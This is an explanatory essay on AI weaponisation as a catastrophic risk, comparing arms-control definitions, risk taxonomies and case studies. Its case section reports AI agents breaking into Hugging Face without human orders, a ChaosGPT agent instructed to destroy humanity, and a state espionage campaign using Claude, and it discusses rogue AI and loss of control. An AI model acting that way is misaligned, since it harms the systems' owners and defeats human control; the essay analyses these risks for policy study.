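# Weaponisation of AI as a catastrophic risk

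## What makes a technology dual-use and a risk catastrophic

Like many technologies, artificial intelligence (AI) has both civilian and military uses. People who study whether someone could use it for mass killing take most of their terms from older work, mainly the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the engineering of hazardous industrial plants.

A general-purpose AI model learns from vast amounts of text, code and other data, and can then do many kinds of task without being programmed separately for each. The same model can serve hospitals, software firms and armies because they all need skills it learns, such as explaining chemistry, writing software and sifting through reports.

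Narrower AI methods had already crossed between these fields. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives two examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, had extended what was possible in aerial combat, and machine learning for drug discovery had done the same for chemical weapons.

### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. Chlorine is one example. Factories and waterworks around the world depend on it, but German forces also released about 160 tonnes of it against Allied lines near Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies, dates modern chemical warfare from that attack. Attackers have used chlorine again in recent years, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons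 (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on chemical weapons.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, because a ban on the substances themselves would also stop legitimate uses such as water treatment. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for something the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The OPCW, in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, calls the rule about intent the general purpose criterion. Under this rule, a tank of chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon if its owner plans to gas a village with it. The clause about quantities matters because intent is hard to inspect, but an inspector can notice a small laboratory with far more of an ingredient than its stated work would explain.

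The equivalent in nuclear physics is enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can produce fuel for a power station or, by enriching the uranium further, material for a bomb. According to *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (The Times of Israel), a bomb needs uranium enriched to 90%, a now-defunct 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67%, and Iran had reached 60% before Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounce nuclear weapons, still allows a government to make nuclear fuel and build up capabilities that leave it only months from a weapon (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

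Inspectors can monitor uranium's enrichment percentage, and for chlorine they can at least monitor the tonnage. It isn't obvious what they would measure for a general-purpose AI model, which draws on the same training whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a poisoner.

### What weaponisation meant before AI

In arms control, weaponisation meant only the physical work of turning a harmful agent into something that people can store, carry and release on a target. By this definition, a flask of anthrax in a freezer is dangerous but not yet weaponised. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Biological weapons*, says that a biological weapon generally has two parts, a weaponised agent and a delivery mechanism. Past state programmes altered germs and toxins to survive mass production, storage and dispersal. They also built bombs, rockets and hand grenades to carry them, and fitted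 spray tanks to aircraft, trucks and boats.

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover components as well as assembled weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents that have no peaceful justification and, in a separate clause, the equipment and means of delivery for using them in war (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The chemical treaty likewise treats each component as a chemical weapon, even if its owner stores the shell and the poison separately.

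Nuclear policy draws the line later, and in 2007 this caused a political row. That December the US government published the main findings of a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of its intelligence agencies, which opened by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in autumn 2003. A footnote explained that the analysts meant weapon design, weaponisation and covert work on uranium, not Iran's declared civil enrichment. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, recounts that the footnote was overlooked in the uproar, although the Bush administration was using sanctions to try to stop the declared enrichment. The agencies also judged, according to World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*, that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to build nuclear weapons eventually if it chose to. On their definition,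 a country could have the necessary knowledge and industry, and be enriching uranium, without having a weapons program. The Carnegie Endowment thought this definition followed the existing rules, since they require proof of work on design and weaponisation.

In *How Much Does Weaponization Matter?*, Clawson (2007) thought the distinction mattered much less. He argued that Iran had only changed the order of its work and had lost no time by doing so. He seems right wherever making the material is the slow part, because a state can enrich first and design the weapon later. The argument is weaker for chlorine, because industry already had plenty of it by 1915 and the hard part was getting the gas into the other side's trenches.

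Iran still shows how far apart these stages can be. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warned that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% could yield as many as ten bombs if Tehran decided to weaponise, but added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). He also said that inspectors had found no systematic programme to manufacture nuclear weapons, as Dawn reported during the war of 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile's location for more than a year and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it.

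A group that knows how a weapon works still needs the material, the equipment, a working design and a means of delivery, and it can fail at each. An AI model that answers questions supplies knowledge, so how much danger it adds depends on what the attacker lacked.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The harm a weapon does also depends on the people at the other end. Hendrycks and Mazeika take their terms for this from risk analysis and safety engineering. A *hazard* is a source of danger with the potential to harm. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, property or systems lie in its way, and *vulnerability* is how susceptible they are to its effects. A notional equation joins them:

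Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The equation is notional because nobody is meant to put numbers into it. "Hazard" covers both a danger's severity and its prevalence, and the multiplication sign indicates only that the terms interact. The equation also describes one hazard at a time, so to get an overall expected risk, an analyst has to weight each hazard by its probability and add up the results.

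Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of an industrial plant that might leak chemicals to show how risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Switching to less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from populated areas reduces exposure, and giving workers protective clothing reduces their vulnerability. Each measure helps even if the owner neglects the other two.

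A chemical leak happens in whatever wind is blowing, but an attacker can wait until the wind blows towards a crowd, and can choose a crowd without masks. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a *threat*, meaning a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. The attacker deliberately increases the exposure and vulnerability terms in the equation, so the safety record of chemical plants is a poor guide to the danger from chemical attack.

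Their longer version divides the whole product by *ability to cope*, the capacity to manage and recover from the harm. If two cities suffered the same release, the one with antidotes and spare hospital beds would have fewer deaths. As the ability to cope approaches zero, the risk grows without limit.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

That limiting case roughly separates existential risks from catastrophic ones. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, while even a terrible catastrophe leaves survivors who can rebuild.

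Writers set different thresholds for "catastrophic". *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ranks crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of government, which at first cannot manage it or manage it badly, and it causes large-scale loss of life or economic activity. An existential event would overwhelm every state. Under this ranking, the same outbreak could be a disaster in a well-run country and a catastrophe in its neighbour. CNAS accepts something close to this, since it warns that AI could make catastrophes more likely and worse by degrading the public information that a state relies on in a crisis, apart from any crisis that AI helps to start.

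In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, over a wide area, and still allows recovery. One of their historical examples, the 1918 influenza pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people, or roughly 3 to 6% of the world's population at the time, so it meets the 10% threshold only if "affects" includes people who fell ill and survived. Laws and company frameworks set their own severity thresholds, which differ widely, so the word "catastrophic" means little unless the writer specifies which threshold applies.

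Under the extended equation, every existential risk is infinite, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion, because recovery is impossible by definition. That may be a fair way to express the stakes, but it cannot rank existential risks against each other, which can be done only by comparing their probabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika have a separate measure for those, which they call nines of reliability. If *p* is the probability that things go right, the number of nines is

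k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. In many settings, engineers can stop adding nines once the remaining failures are acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks have no such stopping point, because humanity could not recover from even one failure. In a deliberately simple model where an existential catastrophe strikes at random at a constant average rate, each additional nine cuts the probability of permanent failure tenfold and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average.

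### Accident, misuse and structure

Equally severe harms can come about in different ways. For some years, people working on AI policy sorted the dangers into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this left out a good deal, and they added a third category, structural risk.

Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. CNAS gives the military example of an exchange of fire that begins by accident because armed forces have built AI into their command and control. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the fear that drones able to navigate and recognise targets by themselves will give attackers a mobile version of the improvised roadside bomb.

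Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people decide, so that even competent and well-meaning leaders come under pressure to do something dangerous. Nuclear deterrence, for example, rests on *second-strike capability*, each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back. If AI became good enough at collecting and combining data to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, a government that feared losing its arsenal might escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. This could happen without anyone misusing an AI system, any system malfunctioning, or any autonomous weapons being involved in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. Their historical parallel is the European railways of 1914, which ran as designed but whose interlocking timetables, on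 one much-debated reading, forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

One way to distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents is to ask whether one person behaving better would have prevented the harm. Many cases of misuse would not have happened if a terrorist had lost interest, and many accidents would not have happened if an engineer had taken more care. In a structural case, the danger would be about the same because the next person would face the same pressures.

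Real cases tend to mix these causes. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did so first and their machine speed put American forces at a disadvantage. If one of those weapons then misfired, the fault would lie partly in the engineering and partly in the competition that put it into service early.

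Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed careless but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. The worry was that calling something an accident excuses the people responsible. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

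Grey and Segerie divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended) and systemic risk. They no longer treat accidents as a separate category, but as a factor that, like competitive races, makes all three risks worse. They also count nation states among the possible misusers and list lethal autonomous weapons under misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use, and by that definition an army that fires such a weapon in lawful self-defence has arguably not misused it.

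## Definitions of AI weaponisation

"Weaponisation" applies whether or not the user is in the wrong, unlike "misuse". Writers on AI risk disagree about what it covers, especially about whether it includes accidents and governments' use of AI against their own citizens.

### A single hazard

Hendrycks and Mazeika put weaponisation first in a list of eight "speculative hazards", which also includes deception by AI systems and the gradual loss of human skills to machines. They don't define it formally. In the main text of their paper, they mention only malicious actors who repurpose AI for destruction and warn that this could lead to other existential risks.

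Hendrycks and Mazeika's appendix goes further, but readers have to infer the meaning of weaponisation from its examples. Some are obvious, such as AI systems for automated cyberattacks. Others concern governments' choices. Military leaders had discussed giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos, and the superpowers had declined to sign agreements banning autonomous weapons. Another example is an automated retaliation system that misfires, starting an exchange that could quickly escalate into a major war nobody intended. Since people would have built that system deliberately, Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to accept that weaponisation can mean deliberately building a weapon without intending the harm it causes.

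The appendix covers both states and "rogue actors". States might prefer to do without AI weapons, but the nation with the most intelligent systems could gain a strategic advantage, which makes it hard for the others to abstain. Rogue actors are under no such pressure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that they would remain dangerous even if every superpower renounced destructive AI and researchers had solved misalignment, because one malevolent or irrational person is enough to pose a threat. Such a person might not need to build anything, since stolen AI systems, unlike warheads, can be copied and pasted.

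Grouping the use of AI weapons by armies and by cults under one heading makes sense if the worry is the technology itself, which could pass from an army to a cult. The grouping is less helpful for deciding what to do, because a treaty between superpowers wouldn't stop a cult, and a superpower with its own AI laboratories could avoid customer identity checks.

### Malicious use and the AI race

A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers by cause instead. "Malicious use" covers people intentionally causing harm with AI. "AI race" covers competition that pushes governments and companies to deploy unsafe systems, or hand control to them, although this is in nobody's interest. "Organizational risks" covers accidents inside AI organisations, and "rogue AIs" covers systems that escape human control.

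"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" splits weapons between two headings. Bioterrorism and the deliberate release of harmful AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) come under malicious use, while autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated warfare come under the AI race. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where all three authors worked, uses the same division on its public page.

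The split between malicious use and the AI race makes most sense as a guide to remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models and legal liability for developers. They recommend countering the race with safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

The division between malicious use and the AI race does not sort weapons neatly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cheap drone swarms to serve terrorists as well as armies, yet discuss them only under the race. They discuss states' biological weapons under both headings, noting in the passage on bioterrorism that some states still run such programmes, and imagining in the passage on military competition leaders who automate bioweapons research and accept a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen. They also place cyberattacks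 under the race, with the example of the Russian military unit that cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, though a criminal gang that did the same for ransom would surely be a malicious user. The categories overlap because a government can acquire a weapon to keep up in an arms race and then use it out of malice.

### Sorting by actor and by harm

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) keeps the term "weaponization" and divides it into types by who is responsible. Its taxonomy is a decision tree for society-scale harms, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use. Its questions, in order, are whether a unified group created the AI, whether the creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended it to harm anyone. Only a yes to the last of these leads to weaponisation. A final question then separates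 "criminal weaponization" from "state weaponization" by whether the creators were acting for a government body. The state branch covers war, civil war and law enforcement.

Intent to harm *anyone* is a low bar, which is useful because lawful defence then counts as state weaponisation regardless of who was in the right. A soldier who fires in self-defence, for example, intends to harm somebody.

The word "creators" is a problem in Critch and Russell's definition. Suppose a terrorist makes nerve gas with the help of a company's chatbot. The company didn't intend this, so a literal reading would classify the case as "worse than expected" or, if the company had foreseen a substantial risk, as "willful indifference". Critch and Russell can't have meant this, because their own discussion of criminal weaponisation is about technology falling into the wrong hands. One of their examples is delivery-drone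 software that somebody adapts so that the drones carry explosives. It seems better to count anyone who adapts or directs a system as one of its creators.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", includes using AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons, and to cause mass harm with them. The weapons named are lethal autonomous weapons, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The wording doesn't specify who the user is, so it covers both armies and lone attackers. But the subdomain belongs to a larger group called "Malicious actors & misuse", which is a poor fit for defensive military uses such as a country's air defences.

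*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the same 24 subdomains as the questionnaire for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The 272 experts placed two neighbouring categories, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", among the five most severe risks. According to a footnote, a harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident.

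Saeri and colleagues concede that the two risks overlap, and that an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding the two together would therefore count some deaths twice.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes hazards that arise when a model succeeds at something people don't want from those that arise when it fails at something they do want. Chin classes CBRN risk as intentional, caused by humans and dependent on a competent model. The accident in Hendrycks and Mazeika's appendix, in which a retaliation system mistakes a false alarm for an attack, is a failure of competence. Better AI would make CBRN attackers more dangerous but might make that mistake rarer, so evidence that models are improving doesn't have the same implications for every risk that writers call weaponisation.

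### Four roles for an AI system

Most of these cases fit a definition based on how people use the system. AI weaponisation is the deliberate use of an AI system as a weapon, in a weapon, to make a weapon or to direct armed force, whoever does it. A retaliation system that fires by mistake still counts, because people chose to put AI in charge of it.

AI's most familiar role is controlling a weapon. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In March of that year, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a drone operating without human oversight hunted down retreating forces in Libya, probably the first battlefield use of a fully autonomous drone. AI can also play this role without full autonomy, as when it steers a missile that a person has aimed.

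An AI system can also be the weapon itself, for example if someone sends an agent to wreck a hospital's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a weak forerunner called ChaosGPT. A month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project turned the model into an autonomous agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it couldn't plan far ahead or hack computers. Whoever set it up may not have been serious, which matters for any definition based on intent.

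AI can help people make a weapon by explaining a synthesis, designing a pathogen or writing malware. Its role ends before the attack, and the finished weapon may contain no AI, so an inspector who took it apart would not learn that AI had helped to make it.

Advising those who use force is the hardest role to classify. Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a commander, who still decides. Maps also inform commanders' decisions, and few people would call a map a weapon. The definition includes advice because it can gradually turn into control, with no single decision to hand control over. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a fictional case in which officials ask AI systems for plans and find them better than their own. Fearing a surprise attack, the officials then give the systems more and more control of retaliation, until a single malfunction starts a war.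 The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows why, if the definition excluded advice, it would be hard to say when a system became a weapon.

Defensive software can similarly become a weapon. A leak in 2014 revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind to automatically detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure. It was suggested that the system might later strike back with no human involved.

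The older definitions cover these roles unevenly. Slattery and colleagues explicitly include making and using weapons in subdomain 4.2, but not advising commanders. Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest to including advice when they raise concerns about nuclear silos, although the AI in that case would have decisive control.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention already regulates dual-use substances based on their intended purpose, under its general purpose criterion, and the biological treaty has a similar rule. The chemical treaty's text, published by the OPCW, permits peaceful, protective and law enforcement purposes, as well as military purposes that don't depend on toxicity.

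*Fundamental Provisions*, by NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical treaty, calls the test of types and quantities the "objective element" of the definition, which also depends on intent. The treaty also uses numerical limits elsewhere. For instance, its definition of a chemical weapons production facility exempts plants that can synthesise less than 1 tonne of the relevant chemicals.

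Parts of the treaty's approach transfer well to AI. The treaty also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people with toxic chemicals, and an equivalent rule for AI would easily cover a program written to guide a missile. The treaty's reference to "types" can also apply to AI. A model specially trained to design toxins needs a justification, much as a stock of nerve agent does, though a defence laboratory might have a good one.

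The criterion is harder to apply to general-purpose models. When a waterworks sells chlorine to a terrorist, the tonne he buys becomes a weapon and the chlorine left in the tank stays lawful. A model on a company's servers can't be divided this way, because it can answer a vaccine researcher and a poisoner at the same time. The criterion can therefore classify uses of a general-purpose model as peaceful or hostile, but not the model itself.

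"Quantities" has no obvious equivalent either. A poisoner might need only a few good answers, and anyone who has a model's files can make unlimited copies. Inspectors could in principle measure the computing power used in training, but this is only a rough guide to a model's general capability and is little evidence of anyone's intent. The best substitute is probably the record of use. A customer with no laboratory who spends weeks asking how to spread a disease is suspicious in much the same way as a small workshop with far too much of one ingredient. But the company running the model holds that record, and if the customer runs a downloaded copy at home, there may be no record to inspect.

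A more basic difference is that an AI agent can take harmful steps that nobody requested. Chlorine stays in its tank until a person does something with it, so an inspector can always ask about that person's purpose.

### Repression and coups

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an exception for law enforcement that expressly includes domestic riot control, so police may use tear gas even though the treaty bans it as a weapon of war. If a definition of AI weaponisation copied this exception, it would cover an armed drone used in war but not the same drone used by police at a protest.

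Critch and Russell take the opposite view and include civil war and law enforcement in state weaponisation. Others treat repression as a separate danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika place surveillance and censorship under "value lock-in", the risk that one group's values become permanent. Slattery and colleagues group malicious surveillance and automated censorship with disinformation, and put the concentration of power in a separate subdomain.

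Hendrycks and colleagues classify rulers' use of AI to hold on to power as malicious use, and call it "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. They count it as a catastrophic risk mainly because AI could let a much smaller group do the surveillance for which totalitarian states have needed millions of willing functionaries. Such regimes have also been vulnerable when a dictator died, and AI systems could give them continuity. With autonomous weapons as well, a small group might keep power permanently. That would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people, because humanity would have lost its long-term potential. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that governments could bring this about while trying to prevent bioterrorism, by putting everyone under surveillance and restricting AI to a few trusted groups.

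This is a good argument for taking repression seriously, but not for calling every instrument of repression a weapon. Repression should count as weaponisation only when it involves armed force, either because AI controls weapons used on a crowd or because armed police act on a list of dissidents that an AI system drew up. Censorship and propaganda should not count, however much damage they do, because the term would then cover most of what a repressive government does with computers. The distinction is not always clear, since the camera network used to compile the list of dissidents may also be used to catch burglars.

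None of these definitions mentions coups. Under Critch and Russell's last question, officers who turned AI weapons on their own government would presumably count as criminals at first and as state actors if they won. A definition that applies to everyone avoids this problem. Under that definition, a coup counts if AI controls the plotters' weapons or directs their troops, but not if AI only drafts the broadcast announcing it. The manpower argument may apply even more strongly to coups, because plotters have needed soldiers who would obey them, and a machine wouldn't refuse on moral grounds to fire on parliament unless someone had built it to.

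### Six cases

Six cases, three of them hypothetical, show where the definitions differ. The first real case is a 2022 experiment in which researchers made a drug-design system search for toxic molecules. The second is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the third, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, in July 2026, although no person had ordered them to.

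Most of the placements below are inferred from each work's wording. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks consistently under their scheme. Critch and Russell's tree applies only to harm across a whole society, so their column shows where a case would go if the harm were large enough.

| Case | Deliberate use as, in or to make a weapon, or to direct force | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues; Saeri and colleagues |
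|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army's drone selects and kills enemy soldiers | Yes | Weaponisation | AI race | State weaponisation | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| A terrorist makes nerve gas with a chatbot's help | Yes | Weaponisation | Malicious use | Criminal weaponisation | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities |
| The 2022 toxic-molecule search | No | Weaponisation | Malicious use | Bigger than expected | Dangerous capabilities |
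| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Borderline | Weaponisation | AI race | State weaponisation | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Armed police arrest dissidents from an AI system's list | Yes | Value lock-in | Malicious use | State weaponisation | Surveillance and influence |
| The Hugging Face break-in | No | Another hazard, such as emergent functionality | Rogue AIs or organisational risks | Not weaponisation | Dangerous capabilities |

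The drone and the nerve gas are easy cases, apart from the disagreement over which heading to use. The toxic-molecule search is harder because Hendrycks and Mazeika list it as an example of weaponisation, although the researchers did not intend to poison anyone. Their work would not count as weaponisation under the general purpose criterion, since research is a permitted purpose and they held designs rather than chemicals. But they demonstrated a capability, and the same designs would be a step towards a weapon if a terrorist had them.

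GTG-1002 is a borderline case because espionage isn't force. Governments don't usually treat the theft of documents as an armed attack, and it would be strange to start doing so because the thief used AI. But an intruder who can spy on a network can often sabotage it too, so the distinction may depend on what the intruder chooses to do next. This question doesn't arise under the definitions that name cyberattacks, because they include all of them.

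The Hugging Face break-in is not weaponisation under any definition that requires a person to have intended an attack. The case is less clear when risks are classified by cause, as Slattery and colleagues also do. They allow an AI system to be the cause, and they call a risk intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so one could code the break-in as intentional even if no human intended it. Calling it weaponisation on that basis would blur the difference between an attack and a loss of control, which need different remedies. The break-in is still relevant evidence, because agents that can do this without orders could presumably do it on orders too.

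## How weaponisation by states differs from misuse by individuals

Few measures against AI weaponisation work on both an air force and a lone poisoner, although a broad definition of the term covers both. State weaponisation is AI weaponisation by a government, its armed forces or its intelligence services. Misuse by individuals is harmful use of an AI system by a private person or small group without a state's authority or resources. It also includes fraud and blackmail, but this section covers only misuse that involves weapons.

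| | State weaponisation | Misuse by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Usually lawful at home, sometimes unlawful under treaties | Almost always a crime |
| Resources | Budgets, laboratories, trained staff, years of time | Savings and a rented room |
| Access to the model | Its own model, or a government contract | A public account or a downloaded model |
| Number of actors | A handful to a couple of hundred | Thousands to millions |
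| Response to deterrence | Usually strong, because a state has a lot to lose | Weak if the attacker expects to die |
| Source of the harm | Often the interaction between rivals | Mostly one act |

### Authority, resources and access

A government that wants a weapon can fund the project and hire engineers, who break no domestic law by building it. International law may still forbid the project, as the chemical and biological weapons treaties do, but no police force can arrest a state. An individual planning a poisoning usually commits a crime well before the attack, by plotting it or acquiring the ingredients, so the police have a chance to intervene. Some AI laws add to this difference by exempting military use entirely.

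An actor's resources affect how much *uplift* it gets from an AI system, meaning the increase in its chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the tools it already has. A state that employs virologists probably gets little uplift from a model that explains basic laboratory technique, while someone without training might get a lot. But the untrained person still lacks a laboratory, whereas the state has one and so may gain more from AI that speeds up work its experts already know how to do.

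Most individuals use a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) through a public account. The company sets the terms, can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and can close the account. A government can negotiate its own terms in a contract, although this may lead to a dispute, as it did between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. A government can also train its own model and hold the *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run it. No company can then refuse its requests.

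The difference in the last row of the table affects how analysts study the danger. Chin classes CBRN misuse as "single-agent", because investigators can trace the harm to one party, and "linear", because each step leads directly to the next. Analysts can map such a case as a sequence of steps and look for one to block. An arms race would presumably count as multi-agent under the same classification, since each side builds because the other does.

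### Easy nukes and safe first strikes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A ban on the research wouldn't have held for long, because somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

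He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes". It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves make its devastation extremely likely. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

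A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", exists when powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, even if none of them has extreme motives. Bostrom's example is an alternative Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so neither superpower had a secure second-strike capability. Whichever struck first could have expected to survive fairly unscathed, and mutual fear could have started a war that both sides dreaded. Bostrom suggests that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI might create a similar situation in future.

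Bostrom's typology includes two more vulnerabilities, neither of which involves a weapon. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, as greenhouse gas emitters would if global warming were several times worse. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a new technology carries a hidden danger, and its inventors destroy civilisation by accident.

Bostrom classifies technologies rather than actors, so the same technology can fall under both of his categories that concern weapons, as biological weapons do. A lone attacker might release a pathogen out of hatred, while a government might release one because it expected to benefit.

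A weapon that is harder to make can still threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. If the same five people could spend a year making a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

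The remedies also differ. To stop every individual, states would need extremely reliable preventive policing, which Bostrom illustrates with a device worn around everyone's neck that continuously uploads video and audio. He doesn't judge whether such a system would be worth its dangers, which include helping despots stay in power. This policing would do little to prevent wars between states and could make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting people. Preventing a state from striking first when it could do so safely requires global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement when their security is at stake.

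### Many independent actors

Bostrom makes the argument about individuals in words, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the chance that one capable person causes a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that this person doesn't is 1 − *p*. If *N* people decide independently of each other, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

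P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 1% with 10,000 capable people, 10% with 100,000, and 63% with 1,000,000. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the individual probability, which would depend on what counts as a catastrophe. But a catastrophe that any one person is very unlikely to cause can become likely across a large population.

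Hendrycks and colleagues write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to cause one. This matches the formula only while the total probability is small. Going from 10,000 people to a million multiplies the number of people by 100 but the probability by about 63, because some years would contain two or more catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. At the same illustrative *p*, the probability would be about 3% a year, or 26% over a decade. These figures are not a forecast, since causing a pandemic takes more than creating a pathogen.

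AI could raise the total by increasing *N*, if it gives more people the necessary skills, or by increasing *p*, if it makes the people who try more likely to succeed. Safeguards and policing aim to reduce both quantities. Changing people's motives would also reduce *p*, but Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5% or 10%.

Halving *p* in the formula cuts a 1% risk to about 0.5%, but Bostrom's reduction is much smaller because he doesn't know how many such people a future technology would require. He spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly across several orders of magnitude, so that needing ten people is about as likely as needing a hundred or a thousand. Halving the number available covers only 0.3 of one order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which removes about 10% of the risk if his uncertainty spans three orders of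 magnitude and about 5% if it spans six.

Bostrom also uses the figure of one in a million, but as a share of the population. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The *p* above is instead a probability per year, and it includes the chance of success.

The assumption of independence fails in several ways. Members of a cell plan together, so five plotters in one cell are closer to one actor than to five. Attackers also copy each other. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy nuke, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Copycats don't change the chance of the first attack, but they make later attacks more likely. But police and governments would respond to the first attack, and might prevent others.

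A shared tool matters more for AI. Suppose everyone relies on the same model, and there is an even chance that its safeguards work perfectly this year. Each person's chance of causing a catastrophe, *p*, is zero if the safeguards work and two in a million if they fail, so the average is still one in a million. With a million people, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 43%, down from 63% when the individual risks are independent, but it rises to 86% in a year when the safeguards fail. The safeguards are worth having, but all the risk now depends on whether they share a flaw that everyone can exploit.

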